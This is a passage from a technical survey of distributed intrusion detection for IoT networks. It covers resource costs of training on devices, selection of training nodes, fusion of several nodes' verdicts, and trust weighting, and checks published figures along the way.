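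Before running the federated tests, Galal removed one serious leak from Edge-IIoTset by rebuilding the dataset from the raw captures with consistent formatting. In the usual version, a missing value appears as "0" in records of normal traffic and as "0.0" in records of attacks. If a classifier treats the values as categories, this difference in any one of four columns is enough to identify every attack. Five of six standard classifiers scored exactly 100% on the usual version when it was prepared in the recommended way.

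Galal also tested centrally trained classifiers on devices whose normal traffic was missing from the training data. Most still did well when the device was a sensor. But on the controller for the pumps and valves, a random forest's balanced accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.508, about the same as guessing. Azad and Atkison, Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues, and Gad and colleagues tested only on traffic from nodes that had taken part in training, so their results don't show how a federated classifier would perform at a node that joins later.

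## Choosing which nodes train when resources are limited

Federated averaging and consensus training both require participating nodes that can train a classifier. A battery-powered sensor with half a megabyte of memory may only be able to run one that has already been trained, so the operator has to decide which nodes do the training. That choice limits what the classifier can learn, because it learns only from traffic that reaches a training node.

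### The costs of observing, running and training

Observing traffic, running a finished classifier and training one each put a different load on a node:

| Role | Memory | Computation | Energy | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | counters for every active flow | a little work on every packet | continuous, since the receiver must stay on | none, or one record per flow if another node classifies it |
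| Running | the finished classifier | one calculation per flow or time window | small per decision, but rises with traffic | alarms and occasional new versions of the classifier |
| Training | stored flows and working space as well as the classifier | many passes over the stored flows | large, in bursts | one model in each direction per round |

Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering IoT Security*, measured the power draw of an ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi microcontroller common in smart-home devices. The board drew 0.355 watts when it only sent sensor readings, 0.630 watts when it also ran simple checks on its packets, and 0.930 watts when it ran a neural network as well. The packet checks therefore added nearly as much to the power draw as the neural network did. The network took up 26 KB, and the team trained it off the board.

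The ESP32 monitored only its own traffic, because monitoring its neighbours' traffic would have required a mode in which it could not keep a stable connection. During a flood attack, the classifier used so much processing time that the device stopped sending its readings. The team fixed this by reserving one of the chip's two cores for the classifier.

A larger board can do much more. Wu, Koshovyi and colleagues (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, built a flood detector on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with 16 GB of memory. The detector averages 80 flow features over each time window and scores the result with an isolation forest, which rates a point as more anomalous when fewer random splits are needed to separate it from the rest. Excluding packet capture, processing a window took 9.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.35 milliseconds for a simple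 threshold. The main program used 21 to 27 MB of memory.

The forest detected 94% of attack windows, and the threshold detected 40%. But the published figures imply that about 99% of the windows contained an attack, so raising an alarm on every window would have given a higher F1 (0.993) than the forest (0.965). The test is therefore weak evidence that the forest is worth the extra resources it uses.

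Wu and colleagues also moved the classifier into a separate program on the same board. Direct calls between the two programs added about 0.9 milliseconds per window, while a message queue added 28 milliseconds and lowered accuracy from 93% to 84%. The team suspects that the queue changed the order of the forest's updates. Observing traffic and running the classifier can therefore be separate roles, but the link between them affects the results when the classifier keeps learning.

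Running a small model can take very little energy. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) estimates that a microcontroller uses 54 to 82 microjoules per decision, which is less than a thousandth of a watt at ten decisions a second. The estimate is based on the chip's data sheet, and another computer prepared the features. The first stage of *CITADEL* (2026), a detector of radio jamming, occupies 6 to 7 KB on a relative of the ESP32 and takes 9.4 to 16.7 milliseconds per decision. The four models that Hakim and colleagues tested are about as small, at 4.7 to 7.9 KB, and took 0.2 to 85 seconds to train.

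The type of classifier also affects how much processor time and energy a node uses. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems in IoT*, ran seven detectors on Raspberry Pi 4 gateways during live attacks. Nearest-neighbour classification used the most of both, as expected, because it compares each new flow with stored training flows. They also found high processor use for decision trees and attributed it to repeated splitting. However, trees split data only during training, so the cause may be the team's software.

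Training a classifier takes much more time and energy than running it. In *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (2025), most drones classified a sample in 8 to 12 milliseconds, but median training time reached 150 seconds per round. One round could therefore take as long as classifying 15,000 samples, and there were 50 rounds. *DART* (2025) reports the energy used by an image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. A batch of 64 images took 1.43 joules with federated averaging and 1.53 with FedProx, or a little over 0.02 joules per image. This is a few hundred times the microcontroller's energy per decision, though the devices and models are too different for a close comparison.

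A higher power setting shortens training but does not necessarily save energy. In *FedJam* (2025), a higher setting cut training time on 16 Jetson boards from 290 to 220 minutes. The boards used less total energy only if their average power rose by less than 32%.

The bandwidth needed to send training updates depends mainly on the model. Updates averaged 373 KB in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (2025), a study of networks inside vehicles, while an update for a linear SVM with 79 parameters is about 0.3 KB.

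### Covering the most traffic within a budget

Suppose each node $j$ has a training cost $c_j$ and sees a set of traffic kinds $T_j$. The operator wants a set of nodes $S$ that covers as many kinds as possible without exceeding the budget $R$:

$$\max_S \ \Bigl|\bigcup_{j \in S} T_j\Bigr| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in S} c_j \le R$$

Take a budget of 4 and these four nodes:

| Node | Cost | Traffic it sees |
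|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | web, name lookups, mail |
| B | 2 | web, name lookups |
| C | 2 | mail, industrial control |
| D | 1 | web |

If the operator starts with the most capable node, A, the remaining unit is only enough to train D. D covers no kind of traffic that A doesn't, so the pair covers three kinds. Training B and C instead also uses four units and covers all four kinds.

The operator could instead add, at each step, the node that offers the most new kinds per unit of resources. Here all four nodes tie at first, with one kind per unit, so the result depends on which one the operator picks. If the operator starts with B, C is added next and every kind is covered. Starting with D also leads to C, but leaves one unit unused and name lookups uncovered.

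Checking every combination avoids this problem. Four nodes have only 16 combinations and 20 nodes have about a million, but 50 nodes have about $10^{15}$, so large networks need a faster method. When every node needs the same resources to train, repeatedly adding the node that contributes the most new kinds always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Deciding what counts as a kind of traffic is harder. Web traffic at a hospital and at a factory may have little in common, and the models that Hakim and colleagues trained on industrial traffic failed on other industrial networks. A node may also carry plenty of mail but have no labelled mail attacks. The operator can give rare or critical kinds a higher value and choose the nodes that maximise the total value covered, but someone still has to set those values.

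### Capable nodes, cluster heads and rotation

Choosing the most capable nodes is simple and reduces the chance that one will run out of memory during training. But hardware is only part of what makes a node useful. In *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks*, Chaudhary, Rajasegarar and colleagues (2026) built a network of nine identical Raspberry Pi boards. Four edge devices sent messages, three routers observed them and trained models, and a coordinator averaged the routers' models. The ninth board was an attacker that redirected messages.

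The shared model's best F1 at the first router, which served two edge devices, was 0.90, the same as a centrally trained model's. At the third router, which served one device, its best F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.59 for the central model. Judging from the published figures, the shared model flagged about 20% of harmless one-minute windows at the third router, and the central model 12%. Both models did worse there, so the router's position in the network probably caused the lower scores.

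Chaudhary and colleagues report that training at the routers cut traffic over five hours from 4.5 MB to 378 KB, assuming an hourly exchange of models. They also describe an exchange every ten minutes, which would raise the total to about 2.3 MB, a saving of about half.

Sensor networks often use a similar hierarchy, in which one sensor in each cluster, the cluster head, handles communication with the rest of the network. In *Novel Hybrid Intrusion Detection System for Clustered Wireless Sensor Network* (Sedjelmaci and Feham, 2011), a few detector nodes in each cluster train SVMs and pass support vectors to one another. The cluster heads then exchange the results. On average, $1.6r^2d$ detectors monitor each radio link, where $r$ is the radio range and $d$ is the density of nodes. With a range of 10 metres and one node per 20 square metres, eight detectors monitor each link.

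This design uses extra computation to save radio energy. Sedjelmaci and Feham cite an estimate that sending one bit uses as much energy as executing 800 to 1,000 instructions. Sending a support vector with four features, at 32 bits each, therefore uses as much energy as executing 100,000 or more instructions.

In a simulation on KDD99 data, 18 detectors reached 98.39% accuracy, compared with 99.07% for central training, a difference of about seven of the 1,080 test connections. But every detector trained on 50 normal and 50 hostile samples, so the experiment did not test clusters with different traffic. KDD99 also contains many duplicates, and the stated shares of normal and hostile test samples add up to 110%.

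Nodes that serve permanently as detectors drain their batteries before other nodes do. Sedjelmaci and Feham replace a cluster's detectors once three-quarters of them have used more than half their energy, choosing new ones by remaining energy and position. They do not measure the effect of this rotation.

The ESP32 figures give a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose four such boards have batteries that last 24 hours at 0.930 watts. If one board is always the detector, it fails after 24 hours and the other three last about 63. If the boards take equal turns, each draws 0.499 watts on average and all four last about 45 hours. Taking turns delays the first failure but makes the other three boards fail sooner. Handing over the role and retraining would also use energy, which would reduce the gain somewhat.

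LEACH, a routing protocol that Heinzelman and colleagues introduced in 2000, rotates cluster heads at random. If a quarter of the nodes should be heads at any time, each node becomes a head with probability 1/4 in the first round. Each node that has not yet been a head becomes one with probability 1/3 in the second round, 1/2 in the third and 1 in the fourth, so every node serves once in four rounds. This rotation shares the load fairly but does not account for the traffic at each node.

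### Selecting clients in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can choose different clients in every round. The standard method is random sampling, which favours no client over many rounds but can miss one in a short run. If the server picks each client with probability 0.1 per round, the chance that a given client never takes part in 20 rounds is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If that client is the only one that sees a particular attack, the model gets no training examples of it.

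Random samples also include slow clients. *RELIEF* (2026) describes training on two Jetson boards, one limited to 60 watts and the other to 15, where the faster board waits for the slower one every round. Resource-aware selection avoids this wait by choosing clients that can finish before a deadline. If four clients need 20, 30, 40 and 150 seconds, a one-minute deadline shortens the round from 150 seconds to 40 but excludes the fourth client's traffic from training.

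Grouping clients of similar speed is a less drastic option. *Lightweight Cluster-Based Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous IoT Networks* (2026) simulates 20 clients in three clusters modelled on Raspberry Pi boards with 1, 4 and 8 GB of memory. The simulation ran on a workstation with 128 GB, so it cannot show how the smaller boards would perform.

Loss-based selection favours clients whose traffic the current model classifies poorly. Each candidate runs the model on its own labelled flows and reports the average loss, and the server picks the clients with the highest losses. This directs training to where the model can improve most, but it also favours clients with mislabelled flows, whose loss stays high however long they train.

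FLAD, the most accurate method in Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' comparison, takes a related approach, giving more training to clients with poor results. FLAD also weights all clients' models equally, so the comparison does not show how much of its lead came from the extra training.

Any rule that favours some clients changes what the classifier learns. Suppose two clients have the same number of flows, but one takes part in every round and the other in one round out of ten. The second supplies about 9% of the training contributions, although it holds half the flows. The server can compensate by multiplying the second client's updates by 10, but a single odd update then has ten times the effect, and a client that the rule never selects has no updates to multiply.

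### Training near recent anomalies

*CyberNFTs* (Selimi, Rexha and Vishi, 2022) suggests saving resources by giving training priority to nodes close to recent anomalies. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

Suppose 20 nodes each record 10,000 flows a day, and at two of them 1,000 of those flows belong to a new attack. The operator has the resources to train on only two nodes. A random pair has a 19% chance of including at least one affected node, while the anomaly rule selects both immediately if the alarms are correct. The classifier then has 2,000 examples of the new attack within a day.

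However, hostile flows make up 10% of the training data and only 1% of the network's traffic, so the classifier will raise too many alarms unless the operator adjusts its threshold. The training data also includes no normal traffic from the other 18 nodes. Galal's random forest did no better than guessing on a pump controller whose normal traffic was missing from training.

The alarms may also be wrong. A busy server can raise more false alarms than a quiet machine under attack raises true ones, so an operator who chooses nodes by alarm count will train on the busy server. An attack that the current classifier misses raises no alarm, so the nodes where it occurs get no priority, and the classifier may go on missing it.

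An attacker can also exploit the rule. If two of the 20 nodes are chosen at random, a node the attacker controls has a 10% chance of selection. Under the rule, the attacker can make its selection almost certain by sending noisy scans past it. Scans elsewhere can also draw training away from the site of a quieter attack.

The rule makes more sense as a supplement. An operator could wait for an analyst to confirm an attack, reserve a fixed part of the training budget for nodes near it, and choose the rest for coverage or at random. This would be slower, but noise alone would no longer determine which nodes train.

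### Central points of failure return

Selimi and colleagues concede that some centralisation is unavoidable if few nodes have enough memory and processing power to run SVMs. Sedjelmaci and Feham similarly point out that the fixed cluster heads in an earlier design give an intruder an obvious target.

When a training node fails, the problem is less urgent than when a central detector fails, because the other nodes can keep running the last classifier they received. Detection gets worse later, as traffic changes and the classifier becomes outdated. In the coverage example, losing C removes both mail and industrial control from future training.

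Training on A, B and C provides backup coverage for web, name-lookup and mail traffic by giving each two training nodes, but it uses 7 units instead of 4. Industrial control traffic still has no backup, because only C observes it.

*A Collaborative Architecture for Distributed Intrusion Detection System based on Lightweight Modules* (Zaman, 2009) describes a system that avoids a central analyser by giving specialised detectors less data to process and letting each consult only the detector below it. This distributes detection, but classifiers that learn from many nodes still have to be trained somewhere.

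Training on only a few nodes also makes each of them more valuable to an attacker. If the server weights training nodes equally, an attacker who controls one supplies half of every shared update when two nodes train, but a twentieth when 20 do.

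## Combining the verdicts of several nodes

In verdict fusion, the nodes usually send their verdicts, often a single bit each, to a machine called the fusion centre. How fusion affects false alarms depends on the fusion rule, whether the nodes make the same mistakes, and whether they all observed the event.

### Counting alarms

The simplest rules count how many nodes raise an alarm. Suppose five nodes observe the same flow, each with a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one node's mistake on a harmless flow makes a mistake by another node no more likely, and the same holds for hostile flows. The chance that at least $k$ of $n$ nodes raise an alarm is then

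$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $p$ is 0.90 for a hostile flow and 0.05 for a harmless one. The last column of the table gives the precision when 1 flow in 10,000 is hostile.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node alone | 0.900 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Any node alarms | 0.99999 | 0.226 | 0.04% |
| At least two alarm | 0.9995 | 0.023 | 0.4% |
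| At least three alarm | 0.991 | 0.0012 | 7.9% |
| At least four alarm | 0.919 | 0.00003 | 75% |
| All five alarm | 0.590 | 0.0000003 | 99.5% |

Under the "any node" rule, a harmless flow passes only if none of the five nodes raises an alarm, which has a probability of $0.95^5$, or 0.774. The other 22.6% of harmless flows cause false alarms. Requiring three alarms lowers both error rates compared with a single node. On a network with a million flows a day, false alarms fall from about 50,000 to about 1,160.

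*Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* traces majority voting to Condorcet's eighteenth-century model of a jury and credits Chow with showing that a weighted majority is optimal when the voters' errors are independent.

### Weighting alarms and silences

A count treats all nodes alike, although some are more accurate than others. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for nodes with known error rates and independent errors. Let node $i$ have detection rate $d_i$ and false-alarm rate $f_i$. An alarm from it is $d_i/f_i$ times as likely if the flow is hostile as if it is harmless. For silence, the ratio is $(1-d_i)/(1-f_i)$. Independence allows the fusion centre to multiply these ratios together, and Bayes' theorem multiplies the result by the odds before any verdict arrived, $b/(1-b)$,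 where $b$ is the base rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{harmless})} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \sum_{\text{alarms}} \ln\frac{d_i}{f_i} + \sum_{\text{silences}} \ln\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}$$

Each node therefore has two weights, one for an alarm and one for silence:

| Node | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Weight of an alarm | Weight of a silence |
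|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.05 | ln 18 = 2.89 | ln 0.105 = −2.25 |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.20 | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the centre should raise an alarm when the flow is more likely hostile than harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the weights must add up to more than ln 9,999, or 9.21. With five strong nodes, four alarms and one silence give 9.31, which is just enough, while three alarms and two silences give 4.17. A flow with exactly three alarms has a 0.6% chance of being hostile. The 7.9% precision in the first table is higher because it also includes flows with four or five alarms.

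The weights matter more when the nodes differ. Suppose two nodes are strong and three are weak. If only the weak nodes raise an alarm, a majority vote labels the flow hostile, but the weighted sum is −1.21, which is evidence that the flow is harmless. If only the strong nodes do, the majority vote labels the flow harmless, but the sum is 3.70, which is evidence that it is hostile. Even if all five raise an alarm, the sum is 9.08 and the flow has a 47% chance of being hostile, so the group would never raise an alarm if missed attacks and false alarms were equally bad.

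Missed attacks and false alarms rarely have equal costs. If a missed attack costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls by $\ln c$. For the five strong nodes, three alarms become enough once $c$ exceeds about 155. Parikh and Chen (2008) also tuned a group of intrusion classifiers to minimise the cost of errors instead of their number, though in their simplified example a false alarm costs more than a missed attack.

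*Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews how these results relate. When all nodes have the same error rates, the optimal rule depends only on how many nodes report an intrusion. The paper also cites a result that reporting an intrusion when any node does, or only when all nodes do, works poorly for large groups.

*Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) points out that the weighted sum is limited by taking each node's alarm threshold as fixed. Choosing the thresholds together with the fusion rule can give better results, but each possible rule needs its own search for the best thresholds. Five nodes already have 7,581 possible rules in which an extra alarm from a node never cancels the combined alarm. Viswanathan and Varshney consider this joint search feasible only for very small groups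 of nodes.

Nodes can also pass a running decision along a chain, without a fusion centre. With two nodes, the best chain performs at least as well as the best arrangement with a centre. But as the number of nodes grows, the probability of missing an attack falls much more slowly in a chain than with a centre. One broken link in the chain can also ruin the result.

A node that sends only a single bit also leaves out how confident it is. If three nodes give a flow scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40, and the alarm threshold is 0.50, a majority vote labels the flow harmless, but the average score of 0.58 would raise an alarm. *TAD* (2022), which combines several detectors of altered attack traffic, compares majority voting, score averaging and a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory. It uses majority voting mainly as a reference, because giving every model an equal vote is a problem when some models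 do well only in certain situations.

### Dempster–Shafer combination

Dempster–Shafer theory lets a node's verdict represent ignorance. The node divides one unit of belief, called mass, among "hostile", "harmless" and "either", where mass on "either" is belief not assigned to one side. Dempster's rule combines the verdicts of two nodes by multiplying their masses.

Suppose node A puts 0.6 on "hostile" and 0.4 on "either", while node B puts 0.5 on "harmless" and 0.5 on "either":

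| | B: harmless (0.5) | B: either (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A: hostile (0.6) | conflict: 0.30 | hostile: 0.30 |
| A: either (0.4) | harmless: 0.20 | either: 0.20 |

The rule discards the conflicting 0.30 and divides the rest by 0.70 so that it adds up to 1. The result is 0.43 on "hostile", 0.29 on "harmless" and 0.29 on "either". The probability that the flow is hostile then lies between the belief, 0.43, and the plausibility, 0.71, which also includes the mass on "either". If B had instead put its 0.5 on "hostile", there would be no conflict, and the combined mass on "hostile" would be $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

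The combined belief of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such alarms are real, because the calculation leaves out how rare attacks are. An operator can add the base rate as a third source, with a mass of 0.0001 on "hostile" and 0.9999 on "harmless". The combined belief then drops from 0.8 to 0.0005.

Gutta (2011), in *A New Distributed Framework for Cyber Attack Detection and Classification*, applied the theory to SVMs. Each of three sensors had five SVMs, one for normal traffic and one for each of four kinds of attack. A fitted curve converted each SVM's score into a probability $P_i$ that the connection belonged to class $i$. The SVM then put mass $P_i$ on that class and $1 - P_i$ on all the others together. Combining the five SVMs with Dempster's rule gives class $i$ a mass proportional to

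$$P_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - P_j)$$

This is always largest for the class with the highest $P_i$, so at each sensor the elaborate combination picks the same class as taking the highest probability. The fusion centre then took a majority vote among the sensors.

On the NSL-KDD test set, which included attacks missing from training, the system labelled 85% of hostile connections as some kind of attack and falsely flagged 2.9% of normal ones. It correctly classified only 31% of remote break-ins and 6% of attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights. The "sensors" were three groups of features from the same connections, and Gutta gives no results for any single sensor, so the experiment doesn't show how much fusion helped.

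The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1984, in which two doctors disagree about a diagnosis. In an intrusion-detection version, node A assigns a belief of 0.99 to a flood attack, node B assigns 0.99 to a port scan, and each assigns the remaining 0.01 to "harmless". The rule multiplies the beliefs for each pair of verdicts and discards the pairs that conflict. Only "harmless" with "harmless" remains, and the rule rescales its product from 0.0001 to 1. The combined result therefore classifies the event as harmless with complete certainty, although each node assigned 0.99 to an attack.

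One reply is that no node should be treated as fully reliable. If each node first moves 10% of its mass to "don't know", the result is 47% for a flood, 47% for a scan and 1% for "harmless". R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which reworks the medical version, likewise ends with odds of 50 to 1 against the diagnosis that both doctors thought unlikely.

Another response is to change the combination rule. *Inter-Domain Fusion for Enhanced Intrusion Detection in Power Systems* (2021) argues that Dempster's rule suits sources that are all reliable, which intrusion detectors are not, and prefers a disjunctive rule. This rule assigns the product of two masses to the union of the two claims, so in the example 98% of the mass goes to "flood or scan". But agreement no longer strengthens a conclusion. If two nodes assign masses of 0.6 and 0.5 to "hostile", the combined mass is 0.3, less than either node assigned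 alone.

*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination and the Foundations* argues that Dempster–Shafer theory itself is contradictory. For a plain choice between hostile and harmless, the log-likelihood weights seem better whenever someone can measure the nodes' error rates, since the weights include the base rate from the start. Dempster–Shafer theory is more useful when a node often cannot give a verdict.

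### When the nodes make the same mistakes

Assuming that nodes make independent errors is optimistic. Suppose an operator copies one classifier to five nodes that all see the same flow. The nodes compute the same features and reach the same verdict, so five votes provide no more information than one. Every counting rule then has the single classifier's detection rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.05. The weighted sum does worse because it counts the same evidence five times. Five alarms add up to 14.45, which implies a 99.5% chance that the flow is hostile, when the true chance is 0.2%.

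Much weaker dependence is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the five nodes behave like copies on a fifth of all flows and err independently on the rest. The false-alarm rate of the "at least four" rule becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.00003 \approx 0.010$$

which is over 300 times the rate with full independence. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision falls from 75% to 0.9%.

Thomas and Narayanaswamy, in *Mathematical Basis of Sensor Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, measure the loss through the variance of the nodes' average score. For $n$ nodes whose scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their formula simplifies to

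$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five nodes reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would. By the same analysis, averaging a good detector with an independent poor one is better than using the good one alone only if the poor one's variance is less than three times the good one's, and any positive correlation lowers that limit.

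A fusion centre can correct for dependence between nodes' verdicts if it has enough information about that dependence. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends the weighted sum to include correlations between pairs, triples and larger groups of nodes. Five nodes have 26 such correlations for hostile traffic and another 26 for harmless traffic, while 20 nodes have about a million for each.

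*Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gu, Cárdenas and Lee, 2008) estimates the effect of dependence directly. It treats each complete pattern of verdicts as one piece of evidence and divides the pattern's frequency in hostile traffic by its frequency in harmless traffic. In one illustration with two detectors, the ratio is 5 when both raise an alarm, 2 when neither does, and 2/5 or 1/3 when only one does. So if flagging only the events on which both detectors raise an alarm catches too few attacks, the operator should next flag those on which neither does, which no counting rule would do.

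A test of the method used 30 minutes of web traffic from Georgia Tech, with injected attacks at a base rate of 0.00082. The three detectors were Snort, which uses signatures, and PAYL and NetAD, which look for unusual bytes. An alarm from PAYL alone was stronger evidence of an attack than alarms from both Snort and NetAD without one from PAYL. The number of alarm patterns to estimate grows from eight with three detectors to 1,024 with ten, and most networks have too few labelled attacks to estimate that many.

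### Fused detectors in experiments

Thomas and Narayanaswamy tested several fusion methods on traffic from a university campus. They used half of about two million packets for testing and injected 45 attack packets. PHAD examines packet headers, ALAD examines content, and Snort examines both.

| Detector or fusion method | Attacks detected (of 45) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 10 | 45 | 18% |
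| ALAD | 18 | 45 | 29% |
| Snort | 11 | 400 | 3% |
| Any detector alarms | 28 | 470 | 6% |
| All detectors alarm | 8 | 29 | 22% |
| SVM | 23 | 94 | 20% |
| Neural network | 25 | 131 | 16% |
| Data-dependent weights | 27 | 42 | 39% |

The last method uses a neural network that takes both the traffic and the detectors' verdicts as input, and gives each detector more weight on the kinds of traffic it handles well. It caught nine more attacks than ALAD, the best single detector, with three fewer false alarms. On simulated traffic from 1999, it detected 129 of 190 attacks, while Snort detected 96, and its false-alarm rate was a tenth of Snort's. The campus result is promising, but all 45 attack packets came from one tool, so a network that learned the patterns in that tool's traffic would also do well.

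The "any" and "all" rows cannot both be right. The three detectors made 39 correct detections between them. If all three detected the same eight attacks, they detected at most 23 different attacks, not the 28 in the "any" row. Similarly, if they shared 29 false alarms, there were at most 432 different false alarms, not 470.

Thomas and Narayanaswamy trained the detectors on different data in the 1999 test and expected this to make them independent. They did not measure whether it did, and their counts suggest it did not. Independent detectors with so few false alarms would almost never flag the same harmless packet among roughly a million. The "all" row has 29 such packets, and even the "any" row implies at least ten with more than one alarm.

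*Hybrid Architecture for Distributed Intrusion Detection System Using Semi-supervised Classifiers* (Khonde and Ulagamuthalvi, 2020) takes a majority vote among a decision tree, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier, all trained on NSL-KDD. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 95% for the best single classifier to 98% for the vote, and that the false-positive rate fell from 12% to 5%. However, calculating the rates from the paper's counts of correct and incorrect labels gives an accuracy of 98.8% for the decision tree and 98.9% for the vote, with false-positive rates of 0.9% and 0.45%.

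If "positive" means hostile, the counts also allow a rough test of whether the classifiers err independently. If they did, a majority vote at these error rates would have a false-alarm rate of 0.44%, almost exactly what the vote achieved, and would miss 0.14% of attacks. The actual vote missed 1.45%, about ten times as many. The classifiers therefore seem to have raised false alarms on different flows but missed the same attacks. This is only suggestive, because the number of test records differs between classifiers. Shared misses are plausible, though, because all three learned from the same labelled attacks and features, so an attack that resembles normal traffic in those features is likely to fool them all.

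The nodes need to differ in the data they observe and learn from, as well as in the type of classifier they use. A node that reads a server's logs may detect an attack whose network flows look ordinary, while a second flow classifier would probably miss it.

### Events that only one node sees

Voting also fails when most nodes did not observe the attack. Suppose an intruder moves between two machines in one office, and only that office's node observes the connection. That node raises an alarm, four other nodes do not, and the majority vote labels the event harmless. Pooled decision trees can fail similarly when only one node's trees have learned to detect an attack.

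The weighted sum is wrong in the same way if it includes the four silences. With strong nodes, it is $2.89 - 4 \times 2.25 = -6.11$. But a node that cannot see an event is silent whether or not the event is hostile, so the ratio for its silence is 1, the correct weight is $\ln 1 = 0$, and the sum should be 2.89.

To leave out the right nodes, the fusion centre has to work out which verdicts concern the same event and which nodes could have observed it. A simple procedure has four steps:

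1. Each node reports the addresses, ports, protocol and start time of any flow that raises an alarm.
2. The centre groups reports with matching addresses, ports and protocol whose times fall within a short window.
3. It uses a map of the network to find which other nodes the flow should have passed, and asks them for their verdicts.
4. It combines the verdicts of those nodes only.

If two strong nodes both raise an alarm on one flow, the correct sum is 5.78. But if their clocks differ by more than the matching window allows, the centre records two events, each with one alarm and one silence, and each scores only 0.64. A window that is too wide can merge separate connections. Matching also fails where a router rewrites addresses, unless the centre has a record of the translation.

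More elaborate systems match alarms by their likely cause. *Model-based Intrusion Assessment in Common Lisp* (Goldman and Harp, 2023) describes Scyllarus, which combines reports through abduction, a search for the events that best explain them. This can connect alarms from a network detector and a host's logs even when they share no flow record.

A node can also ask its neighbours to classify an event that only it observed. In Bennati and Jonker's *PriMaL* (2017), a node that is unsure sends its measurements to its neighbours. Each neighbour runs its own one-class SVM and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the node weights these answers by confidence. In simulations, this was not significantly less accurate than a central detector, but the data were artificial. On a real network, a neighbour can judge only whether the flow would be normal in its own traffic, and the measurements sent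 to it may be private.

Matching prevents nodes that did not see a flow from outvoting one that did, but it adds no evidence. The lone alarm's score of 2.89 is still far below the threshold of 9.21. For one node's alarm to pass that threshold at a detection rate of 0.90, the node's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 11,000. An operator who wants to catch intrusions that only one node sees has to improve that node or accept more false alarms from it. Alarms from nodes that see the same flow can support one another, but these nodes are also the most likely to make the same mistake, because they compute their features from the same packets.

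Grouping alarms can greatly reduce the number that reach an analyst. *Combining ensemble methods and social network metrics for improving accuracy of OCSVM* (2015) describes a detector for industrial control networks that uses several one-class SVMs. It groups their alarms by source and sorts the groups by severity, which turned 10,507 alarms into 22. This saves the analyst reading time but does not make the underlying verdicts more accurate. If a group raises an alarm whenever any of its flows does, it applies the "any node" rule to flows instead of nodes. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per flow, a group of 50 harmless flows has about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

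Fusion also does not filter out alerts triggered by benign activity, such as approved security scans. Five accurate nodes will all report the scan, and their agreement will give it a high score.

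## Weighting nodes by trust

The best weights for combining verdicts are calculated from each node's error rates, which an operator can measure if the errors are accidental. But an attacker who controls a node can choose its errors, for example by letting it answer correctly for months and then making it report that one particular attack is harmless. Systems designed for this give each node a trust weight, which sets how much its verdict counts, and revise it as evidence about the node comes in.

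### Where the evidence comes from

One way to check a node is to send it a test alarm whose correct answer the sender already knows. *Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) describes a network of host-based detectors that test each other this way. A detector that cannot decide whether something is an attack asks its peers, and the tests look like these requests. The sender can take them from a database of known malware, from past intrusions that an administrator has confirmed, or from a honeypot, a decoy machine that attracts attackers. Tests give quick results, but they cover only attacks that are already understood.

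A node can gain trust when its verdicts match those of its peers. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it works only while honest reports outweigh false ones. *A Cooperative Statistical Approach for Abnormal Node Detection with Adversary Resistance* (Huangfu and Bai, 2023) studies clusters whose members report whether their cluster head is dropping packets. Its method discards reports that are far from the rest. Huangfu and Bai prove that missed detections and false alarms both become exponentially rarer over time if and only if dishonest nodes send less than half of the cluster's traffic. A single dishonest node that sends a lot of traffic could therefore outweigh several honest nodes that send little. In intrusion detection, rewarding agreement would also penalise a node that is the only one to detect an attack.

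The third source is later confirmation by an analyst. It measures how a node handles real events, but it is slow. Analysts seldom investigate unless there is an alarm, so they find a node's false alarms much more often than its missed attacks. Confirmed attacks are also scarce, as they were at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied.

### The beta formula

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turned a record of good and bad results into a trust score for online marketplaces. For a node with $r$ correct answers and $s$ wrong ones, it is

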